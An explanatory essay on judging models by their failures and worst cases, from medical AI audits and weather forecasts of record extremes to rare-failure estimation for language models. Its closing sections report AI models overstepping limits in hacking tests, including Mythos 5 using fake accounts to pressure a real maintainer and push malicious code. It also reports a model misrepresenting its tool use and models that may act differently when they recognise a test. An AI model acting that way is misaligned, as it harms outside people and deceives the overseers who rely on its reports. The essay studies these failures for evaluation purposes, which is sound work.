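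The auditors first record what the system is for, what benefit it should bring and where in a patient's care a mistake could occur. They gather the data, the model version and the results of earlier tests. They then examine every available false positive and false negative for common features, ideally alongside cases the system got right. They also test the system on groups of patients chosen in advance and may alter inputs to see what makes it fail.

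Their main example is a system for detecting hip fractures. The auditor noticed that patients with abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease, appeared unusually often among the errors. This led to a second round of labelling to find all patients with such abnormalities, including those the system had diagnosed correctly. The error rate was 50% for these patients and 2.5% overall. The audit report recommended further monitoring and suggested excluding patients with deformed hips from the system's intended use if the problem was confirmed.

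The hip-fracture audit graded each risk on two scales from 1 to 4.

| Scale | Score of 1 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | No injury and no treatment needed | Possible injury or death, and extreme loss of trust |
| Occurrence | At most once in six months | Several times a day |

Auditors can add a third scale for how likely staff are to catch the error before it does harm. They combine the scores, usually by multiplying them, into a "risk priority number". Multiplying can give odd results, since a fatal error that happens at most twice a year scores 4 × 1, the same as a harmless one that happens several times a day. Liu and colleagues warn that auditors should use the number only to decide which risks to address first, not to measure safety. They also recommend naming in advance any outcomes so severe that they should never happen, which partly solves this scoring problem.

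Liu and colleagues would like developers and hospital staff to do the audit together. Developers can retrain the model or change its threshold for raising an alarm, while a hospital can add human checks, restrict the system's use or withdraw it. But few people have both the clinical and the technical skills, and Liu and colleagues do not settle who should be responsible.

Later proposals focus on monitoring systems already in use. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* compares this with monitoring drugs after approval, when a larger and more varied group of patients can reveal problems that trials missed. *From eminence to evidence to intelligence-based medicine*, a proposal for emergency departments, argues that a system should not judge its own failures. A separate program would compare its output with doctors' decisions and patients' outcomes and pass cases to human reviewers,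 under a board independent of the system's operators.

Reporting guidelines require trials of medical AI to analyse errors. *Detecting Algorithmic Errors and Patient Harms for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Kale, Hogg and colleagues, 2024) describes a plan to review how researchers look for these errors and for harm to patients in randomised trials.

### From a worst case to a cause

A worst case is a good place to start looking for a cause when the failure would do serious harm, or when someone can easily find or create similar cases. Investigators can first change one suspected feature at a time and rerun the model. If the model recognises a tumour after the metal implant is edited out of the image, the implant becomes the main suspected cause, although the editing could have changed something else. Investigators can then collect new cases with the same feature, without regard to whether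 the model gets them right.

Testing whether a failure reveals a cause needn't take many cases if the effect is large. Suppose the hip-fracture system's first known failure was on a patient with abnormal bones. If the system fails on half of such patients, there is a 99% chance that it will fail on at least two of the next ten. If it fails on them no more often than on anyone else, the chance is only 2.5%. Ten patients would therefore be enough for a fairly confident answer. The original failure can't be one of the ten, because it prompted the test.

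Smaller effects take far more data to detect. Distinguishing a failure rate of 5% from one of 2.5% would require about 400 patients with the suspected feature, and a hospital might not see that many for years. One failure is a poor guide to causes like these, and it makes more sense to start with a random sample of failures and count.

Developers need to test a repair on cases they did not use to find the problem. Ng recommends dividing the development data, which developers use to improve a model, into a part they read and a larger part they never look at. If performance improves much faster on the part they read, they have fixed the failures they saw without fixing the cause.

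## Whether failures can be used to compare two predictors

One model's failures are a biased test for comparing it with a rival. The cases were picked because the first model got them wrong, so the rival will usually do better on them, even if the two models are equally good. Developers test a repair on fresh cases for the same reason.

### One model's worst case, shown for both

Suppose that models A and B both have the invented predictor's distribution of errors, with a median of 1%. They tend to find the same cases difficult, so the logarithms of their errors have a correlation of 0.8:

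A's error = 1% × exp(0.843 a)

B's error = 1% × exp(0.843 b), with b = 0.8 a + 0.6 e

Here a and e are independent standard normal random numbers, and e covers whatever makes a case hard or easy for B alone. Somebody tests both models on 1,000 cases and prints the case with A's largest error. On that case a is typically 3.198, which gives A an error of about 15%. Nobody looked at B's errors when choosing the case, so e is zero on average and

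B's typical error = 1% × exp(0.843 × 0.8 × 3.198) ≈ 8.6%

B will have the smaller error about 86% of the time. Even if all B's errors were 1.7 times as large, B would still have the smaller error about half the time.

Model A's largest error comes partly from difficulty that both models face and partly from bad luck that affects only A, so model B usually has a smaller error on that case. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The less correlated the models are, the better B looks. B's typical error on A's worst case is 12.9% with a correlation of 0.95, and 3.8% with a correlation of 0.5.

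A team can also be misled when it compares a model with its successor on the old model's worst case. If the team retrains the model with a new random seed and changes nothing else, the error on that case will usually fall, and the team may mistakenly believe it has fixed something.

### Rules that treat both models alike

One remedy is to show both predictors' errors on each one's worst case. If A and B are equally good, each will typically look better on the other's worst case, by the same margin. If B's errors are half the size of A's, the typical errors are 15% for A and 4.3% for B on A's worst case, and 8.6% for A and 7.4% for B on B's worst case. B then has the smaller error on both, though only slightly smaller on its own worst case.

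An author with room for one case could rank the cases by the average of the two models' log errors and print the top one. This favours neither model, but even if the two were equally good, the larger error would be at least 1.4 times the smaller in half of such tests. Printing the case with the largest error made by either model is worse. It also treats the models alike, but for equally good models the figure would typically show an error of about 17% for one and 9% for the other, and chance alone would decide which model looked worse.

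It is better to compare two predictors on all their failures than on their worst cases alone. For classifiers, only the cases on which exactly one model fails help to tell the models apart. Suppose that A alone fails on 20 of 1,000 cases and B alone on 10. If the models were equally good, each of these 30 failures would be equally likely to come from either model, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 10% of the time. This calculation is an exact form of McNemar's test.

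### The forecaster's dilemma

Selecting test cases by their outcomes can also be unfair, even if the selection ignores both models' errors. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that if people judge forecasts only after a disaster, always predicting disaster becomes a good strategy, and careful forecasters must choose between being honest and looking good. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, economists who had predicted it gained a reputation for foresight. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for not warning the public before an earthquake that killed 309 people in L'Aquila, though Italy's supreme court later acquitted them.

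They demonstrated this with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with variance 2/3. The perfect forecaster forecasts the predictable part. The unconditional forecaster always forecasts zero, the long-run average. The extremist adds 2.5 to each of the perfect forecaster's forecasts. The table gives their mean squared errors over 10,000 outcomes, and over only the outcomes above 1.64, the largest 5%.

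| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on extreme outcomes. When an outcome is above 1.64, most of its size usually comes from the unpredictable part. These outcomes average about 2.06, of which only a third, or 0.69, was predictable. The perfect forecaster therefore falls short by about 1.4 on average, while the extremist overshoots by only 1.1.

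The ranking is correct if most of the variation is predictable. The dilemma should therefore matter less for physics surrogates, whose inputs determine the correct answer, than for forecasts of the weather or the economy.

Lerch and colleagues found the same problem in real forecasts of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. Of four statistical models, the one whose parameters and volatility could change over time was the most accurate for both variables. When they scored only the quarters with the lowest growth, about 10% of the total, that model fell behind a simpler one with fixed parameters. On the quarters with the highest inflation, it came third of four on their main measure. Scoring only those high-inflation quarters also made all four models look better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes little sense.

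Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, recommends grouping cases by what the model predicted rather than by what happened. His setting is a supermarket that forecasts daily sales. Every item that sold nothing was over-forecast, because no sensible forecast is below zero, and this would be true even of a perfect forecast.

How items are grouped affects whether their forecasts look accurate. Suppose that 900 items sell two a day on average and 100 sell eight, with the usual random variation for sales, and that the forecasts give these averages exactly. Among the items that happened to sell five, the average forecast is 3.3, so the forecasts look too low. But if the items are grouped by forecast instead, each group's average sales match its forecast. A manager who checks only the best-selling items will find under-forecasting however good the forecasts are.

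### Scores that stress extremes fairly

Forecasts that give probabilities allow another solution. A scoring rule gives a penalty S(F, y) to a forecast distribution F when the outcome is y. It is proper if, for all distributions F and G,

average of S(G, Y) ≤ average of S(F, Y) when Y really follows G

A score is proper if forecasters can't expect to do better by reporting something other than what they believe. The Brier score is an example for events that either happen or don't. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of a flood is 10%, the expected penalty is 0.09 for a forecast of 10% and 0.90 for a forecast of 100%. Counting only the years with floods reduces the penalty for a forecast of 100% to zero, so the score is no longer proper.

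For quantities such as temperature, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). It applies the Brier score to every possible threshold z and adds up the results. The weighted version multiplies each threshold's contribution by a weight w(z):

weighted CRPS = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome y is at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y is at most z and 0 otherwise. To stress extremes, the evaluator sets w(z) to 1 above some high threshold and 0 below it. The weight depends on z, not on y, so every case still counts, including those without an extreme outcome.

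Suppose the record temperature is 40 °C and an honest forecast is a bell curve centred on 41 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the temperature reaches 43 °C, the weighted penalty is 1.45. If it reaches only 38 °C, the penalty is 0.60, because the forecast gave a high chance of a record that didn't happen. A forecaster who exaggerates by 2 °C lowers the first penalty to 0.23 but raises the second to 2.44. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, weighting restored the correct order, with average penalties of 0.018 for the perfect forecaster, 0.019 for the unconditional one and 0.575 for the extremist.

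If the threshold in a weighted score is so high that no outcome in the test exceeds it, the forecast that gives extremes the lower probability gets the better score, even if that probability is too low. In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were not consistently better than ordinary ones at identifying the better of two forecasts.

### AI weather models and record-breaking extremes

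The forecaster's dilemma is central to a current dispute about AI weather models. These models learn from decades of past weather, and their average error is now similar to or lower than that of forecasts computed from the equations of physics. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can also predict weather more extreme than any in their training data, in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. Earlier studies of individual events had disagreed. In slides on the work, Zhang and colleagues note that AI models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well but did worse than a physics-based model on that year's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest.

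Zhang and colleagues collected every case in 2020 that went beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for the same place and calendar month. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can produce many of these. On these records, the European weather centre's physics-based forecast, HRES, had smaller errors than three leading AI models at almost every lead time. The AI models also underpredicted heat records, by an amount that grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature exceeded the old record. The researchers suggest that these models have a soft cap near the most extreme values they were trained on. A press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) quotes one of the researchers calling physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

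The growing shortfall is weaker evidence than it looks. In the simulation above, the perfect forecaster, which has no cap, falls short on average by two thirds of the outcome, or 1.3 for an outcome of 2 and 2.0 for an outcome of 3. The AI models in the study produce a single forecast and typically learn by minimising squared error, which teaches them to predict the average of the possible outcomes. They should therefore show some of the same pattern.

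Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and added other tests. HRES also did better than the AI models at predicting whether a record would be broken, on a measure that counts false alarms. It still did better when they used only cases in which both HRES and an AI model had forecast a record, a selection close to the one Tichy recommends. But when Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues repeated this last comparison on a coarser grid in *Beyond the record* (2026), they got less consistent results. For heat, whether HRES or the AI models did better depended on which dataset they treated as the truth, and for wind the AI models did better on one of the two datasets.

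Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert et al., 2026), a later study that directly tests the effect of the scoring method. It compared HRES with three AI models on records set in 2022. The table converts the study's error rates for heat into counts per 100 records that occurred, over lead times of one to ten days.

| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
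|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES generally came first when the researchers scored only the records that occurred, but it came last at longer lead times when they used a weighted squared error that covers every case. Neither score is neutral, since the first ignores false alarms and the second can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. By the table's counts, choosing HRES over Aurora means about 3.3 extra false alarms for each extra record correctly forecast. A city might accept that if it can respond by opening cooling centres cheaply, but it might not if it has to close its schools.

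Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, tried to remove such differences in caution. They converted every model's forecasts into probabilities by the same statistical method, then scored them with the weighted CRPS. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time they tested. This score measures how much information a forecast contains, not whether its value is right. A forecaster who knows that a model regularly understates heat can correct for it, but someone who reads only the raw number can't.

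The fairest comparison is probably between systems that issue probabilities. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two AI systems against the European centre's ensemble, a set of 50 physics-based forecasts from slightly different starting points. They set the thresholds from past weather and scored every case on land in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI systems' Brier scores for heat records were 21% and 24% better than the physics ensemble's. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than all 50 physics-based forecasts, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's misses to about the AI level, but its weighted scores were still worse.

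Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the AI advantage for heat grew at a threshold further beyond the record. Two days ahead, the AI system WeatherNext 2 had a weighted score 21% better than the physics ensemble's at the old record and 61% better far beyond it. Yet when records did occur, its errors were 3% larger than the ensemble's at the first threshold and 18% larger at the second. Nearly all of its advantage at the old record came from cases in which no record fell, because it gave fewer false alarms. That is a real merit, but it isn't evidence that the system predicts extreme heat better when it occurs. The higher threshold also had only 28 occurrences, some probably from the same heatwave, so the 61% may partly reflect the weakness of weighted scores when extremes are scarce.

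Researchers also disagree about which records occurred, because they usually take the truth from one of two reconstructions of the weather. Wessel and colleagues found that these contained 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for 2022, with only 317,268 in common. The AI systems clearly did better when judged against one reconstruction, but the results were mixed against the other. Their Brier scores for records were 7% to 19% better when judged against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, on which neither AI system had trained directly.

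For heat, these results are good evidence against the claim that AI models can't forecast beyond the record. The question is less settled for wind. In the tests by Van Velthoven and colleagues, one of the four AI systems did worse than the physics ensemble on wind records throughout, and two others lost their advantage on the most extreme winds at longer lead times.

A benchmark built only from disasters would reward a model that predicts disaster too often, so it needs ordinary weather too. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) collected heatwaves, freezes, storms and other events from 2020 to 2024, using disaster databases, news reports and scientific papers. To avoid rewarding such a model, it added marginal events for heatwaves, freezes and severe storms.

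### Test sets filtered by one model's failures

Some language benchmarks select large numbers of cases because a model failed on them. Absolute scores on a test made of one model's failures are a poor measure of ability, and the test may also misrank other models. In an invented example, models A, C and D each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the test keeps only the 200 that A got wrong. C, which was built from the same base model as A, fails on 120 of them, while D fails on 60. A therefore scores 0% on the filtered test, C 40% and D 70%, although all three are equally accurate on the full set.

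Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 language models in turn to filter out easy questions. They found that filtering with a stronger model lowered the other models' scores more. In smaller experiments on tests whose questions people had written to fool a particular model, that model's score fell disproportionately.

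Bowman and Dahl raised a related objection in the same year. They argued that this kind of selection can remove whole types of question that the filtering model already answers well, even if those types are essential to the task. A rival model that still fails on them would then lose no points for it.

*Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) reviews the filtering experiments and notes that the order of the models changed with the choice of filter. A model also ranked lower when the filter was its own base model. C has a similar disadvantage in the example, because it shares a base model with A, the filter. Some of the reordering may not be unfair, because filtering pushed scores towards chance level, where they are so close together that small accidental differences can change the order.

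The models in those experiments are obsolete, but the problem remains. According to *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, some recent benchmarks drop questions that a set number of models in a panel answer correctly. This spreads the disadvantage over several models, but models released later don't share it. When a new model beats the panel on such a test, part of its lead may come from how the organisers chose the questions.

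Filtering can also favour the models that do it. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, keeps harmful questions only if models from at least two of five families refused to answer them. That could make those families look safer than others. The researchers therefore compared 15 models from the five families with three models from other families on 2,345 questions, reasoning that bias would put all five families ahead. With only three models from other families, the comparison can't easily separate bias from a real difference in safety.

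Organisers can check this more directly by also ranking the models on a random sample of the questions taken before filtering. If the order changes by more than chance would explain, the filtered ranking depends on which models' failures the organisers used. The sample needs to be large, because strong models will answer most of its questions correctly and differ on only a few.

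## How much a rare failure matters when a model is widely used

A test set built from failures can't be used to estimate a model's failure rate, which matters a great deal when the model is widely used. An engineer may run a surrogate a few thousand times in all, while people send popular language models billions of requests. A failure with a probability of one in a million per use has about a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 test cases, but a billion uses should produce about 1,000 such failures.

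### Test size and scale of use

If each use fails independently with probability p, then

chance of at least one failure in n tests = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

expected failures in N uses = N × p

| Failure rate | Chance of appearing in 10,000 tests | Expected in a million uses | Expected in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 100 | 100,000 |
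| 1 in a million | 1% | 1 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 0.01 | 10 |

This explains part of the disagreement over which case to show. Someone who sends a model 1,000 requests a year has a 0.1% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million failure, so typical cases are a good guide to what they will get. The company that runs the model is responsible for all 1,000 failures. It can ignore them if each wastes a minute of somebody's time, but not if each helps somebody build a weapon. Publishing the whole distribution of test errors doesn't help here, because 10,000 test cases will probably contain no example of the failure.

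If n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it comes from the same calculation as the Wilks rule. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rate could still be 0.03%, or 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Ruling out a rate of one in a million at the same confidence takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

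Label errors can easily outnumber very rare failures. If a model fails once in a million answers, an automatic grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

The same arithmetic applies to repeated tries of a single prompt, the text that a user sends. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one the next time. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave 5,694 safety-test prompts to a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, five times each. On 4,923 of the prompts, all five answers were safe. When they tried each prompt another 150 times, 790 of those 4,923 (16%) produced at least one unsafe answer. The overall share of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50% in the short test to 7.54% in the long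 one. Five tries per prompt were therefore enough to measure how often the model failed, but not to find all the prompts that could make it fail. Some of the 790 are probably grading errors, since the automatic grader agreed with a human on only 80% of 200 answers and 150 tries give it many chances to be wrong.

### Forecasting from near misses

Testing millions of prompts is expensive, so Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, looked for a way to forecast failures from a small test in which none occur. They rely on the fact that a prompt that got a safe answer may have come close to getting a harmful one. For each test prompt, they calculate the probability that the model will give the harmful answer, either from the probabilities the model assigns to each word or by sampling many answers. Let p(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches.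 For large n, they assume that

−ln p(n) = C / nᵏ

They estimate the constants C and k from the ten riskiest test prompts and then extend the curve to larger n.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. If p is that minimum chance, −ln p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, one prompt in 10,000 has at least a 5% chance and one in 100,000 at least a 13% chance. A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts, and perhaps seen no harmful answer, could then expect the riskiest of 100,000 to produce it about one time in eight.

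Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they used a sample of 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all their settings, 72% were that close, and forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some must have been off by a factor of thousands. Many of these probabilities were tiny, however, and the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

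The larger sets in these tests were at most 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones, and both contained the same kind of prompt. Real users' prompts vary more. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user messages marked as toxic, forecasting the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, extending the curve from 250 prompts to 2,050 gave a result about 60 times too low.

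Like the fitted curves described earlier, these forecasts can be wrong if the tail changes shape beyond the data or if the small set lacks a rare kind of prompt. The researchers address this by training the model itself so that its riskiest prompts follow the curve. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training the model directly to be safer.

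### Replaying real conversations

Researchers at OpenAI avoid the problem of artificial prompts by starting from what users wrote. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then counts the replies that show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers use the simulated rate of each kind to forecast its rate after release. The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

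Some of OpenAI's usual safety tests consist of prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared how well these tests and the simulation predicted whether a kind of disallowed content would become more or less common with the next release. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times, while the tests got it right 7 times, about as often as chance.

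Predicting the rates themselves was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's, partly because many rates hardly changed. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated software and the real software, and they expect to reduce those differences.

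They also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 and found none. If their audit detects anything that occurs at least ten times, as they assume, it would very probably have caught any new kind with a rate above about 0.003%. At a rate just below that, a billion replies would still include almost 29,000 cases. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of a million. The chance of it appearing is about 10%.

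The simulation does have an important advantage over artificial tests, which models often recognise and may then treat differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether each session was a test, it classified at least 98.9% of the sessions from every traditional test as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

### Multiplying larger probabilities

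Even a very large sample of conversations contains too few examples of the rarest failures. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present a method called RareTrap that approaches a rare event in stages, so that

P(rare event) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × P(stage 3, given stage 2) × …

Each probability on the right is large enough to measure with a modest sample. Engineers have long used the same idea to estimate how often structures fail.

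The researchers studied answers of at least 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and answers that repeat endlessly. Both waste computing power but are otherwise mostly harmless. To measure the rate of very long answers, RareTrap sends the model 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. It then makes small random changes to these prompts until it has 1,000 again. It accepts a change only if the new answer is at least as long as the shortest of the 100. The new prompts represent the top tenth of the original set. RareTrap repeats this process until many of the answers reach 20,000 tokens.

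For one version of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the final set reached 20,000. The estimate is therefore

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

or about 1 in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of purely random prompts would have been expected to produce only one such answer. The saving grows as the event gets rarer. In principle, RareTrap could estimate a probability of one in a million with about 5,500 prompts.

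Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with plain random sampling in four settings and found close agreement, but they make no claim about events much rarer than those, and nobody has shown that the method is accurate for them. RareTrap also needs a measure of severity that rises gradually on the way to the failure, as answer length does, so it couldn't be used for a failure that happens suddenly, with no milder version.

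A more serious limit is that RareTrap's rates hold only for its own prompts. The program uses a helper model's vocabulary to turn random numbers into strings of 40 tokens, which are nothing like what a user would type. Changing the helper changes the prompts and can greatly change the measured rate. For one of Nvidia's models, 54.5% of prompts led to very long answers with one helper and 0.93% with another. The researchers therefore recommend the method for comparing models on the same prompts, not for estimating rates in real use. With one helper, the rates for the ten openly available models they tested ranged from 0.13% to 100%.

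### What one transcript can establish

Many people first hear of a rare failure through a single transcript of a session in which a model did something alarming. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) criticise research on AI scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that a model's developers did not intend) for relying too much on such anecdotes. They compare it with the attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In a famous story from that time, a chimpanzee named Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed for the water and then for the bird. To tell which, one would need to know how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense.

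The usual reply is that one instance proves a behavior is possible. If a developer claims that a model never deceives anyone, one confirmed transcript of deception refutes the claim. This is correct, but a single deceptive sentence establishes little, because a model that picks words at random could produce almost any sentence eventually. The reply is stronger when the transcript contains a long series of purposeful steps, which chance would hardly ever produce.

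A single failure shows that a model can fail, but reveals very little about how often it does. One failure in 1,000 tests is compatible with any true rate between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180. Readers can't estimate the rate if the number of tests isn't reported.

A failure rate can mislead even when the number of tests is known, because it depends on which tests are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four sessions in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents among about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts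 of many kinds and found the same three, a fourth that it already knew about, and nothing else as severe. The rate is 1 in 47,000 by the first count and 1 in 120 million by the second. The second count is reassuring about how widespread the problem was, but it includes a huge number of sessions with no sign of internet access, so the first is more useful for judging what a model does when it has the opportunity.

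### AISI's incident and its replays

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began with one alarming transcript and then measured how often the behaviour occurred. Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of anecdotes had also come from AISI researchers.

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' safeguards off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions from 10 of the runs that went beyond the exercise and affected or targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI described the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new" but could not say how likely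 it was in other settings.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. If the runs were independent, this would be consistent with a true rate from about 10% to 36%. They were not fully independent, because some later runs found and used accounts that an earlier run had left behind. The attack on the open-source project happened in one of the 43 runs, and that count alone would be consistent with any rate from 0.06% to 12%.

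The transcript also left the cause unclear. Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as part of the simulation, so it might have made an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the session from just before the attack, with a program simulating the internet so that nothing could reach a real person. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

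Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. But when they stopped and asked it directly, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack was outside the exercise and would harm a real person. So a lack of evidence can't fully explain what it did. An explicit instruction in the summary not to attack had a much larger effect, though the model still continued in 3 of 25 replays. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would do harm.

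These replays began when the model was about to attack, so they measure how often it continues from that point, not how often it gets there. To find out whether the behaviour occurred more widely, Järviniemi and colleagues used an automated process to write 100 new scenarios. Each was a simulated hacking challenge with a stated target, and began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that its tools' responses were fabricated.

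| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool responses were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

This is much better evidence than the original transcript that the incident was not a fluke. But the 60% is a rate for scenarios modelled on the incident, in which the model has already failed and an attack on an outsider offers a way forward, so it can't be multiplied by the number of users. For GPT-6 Astra, even the rate within these scenarios is hard to interpret, because the model usually recognised the simulation and might act differently in a real network.

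The low rates for Anthropic's newer models have a similar problem, because Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether these models are better behaved or better at recognising tests of their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Mythos 5 considered that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model states that it is in a simulation, partly because some models also state this in real use.

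Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 could also fail on rare occasions, despite their rates of 0%. The 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 implies roughly 300 runs. If the other two models had as many, their true rates in scenarios like these could still be as high as 1%, by the rule of three. The two models also held back for different reasons. Opus 5.5 reasoned mainly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, so it might well attack if the attack were easier.
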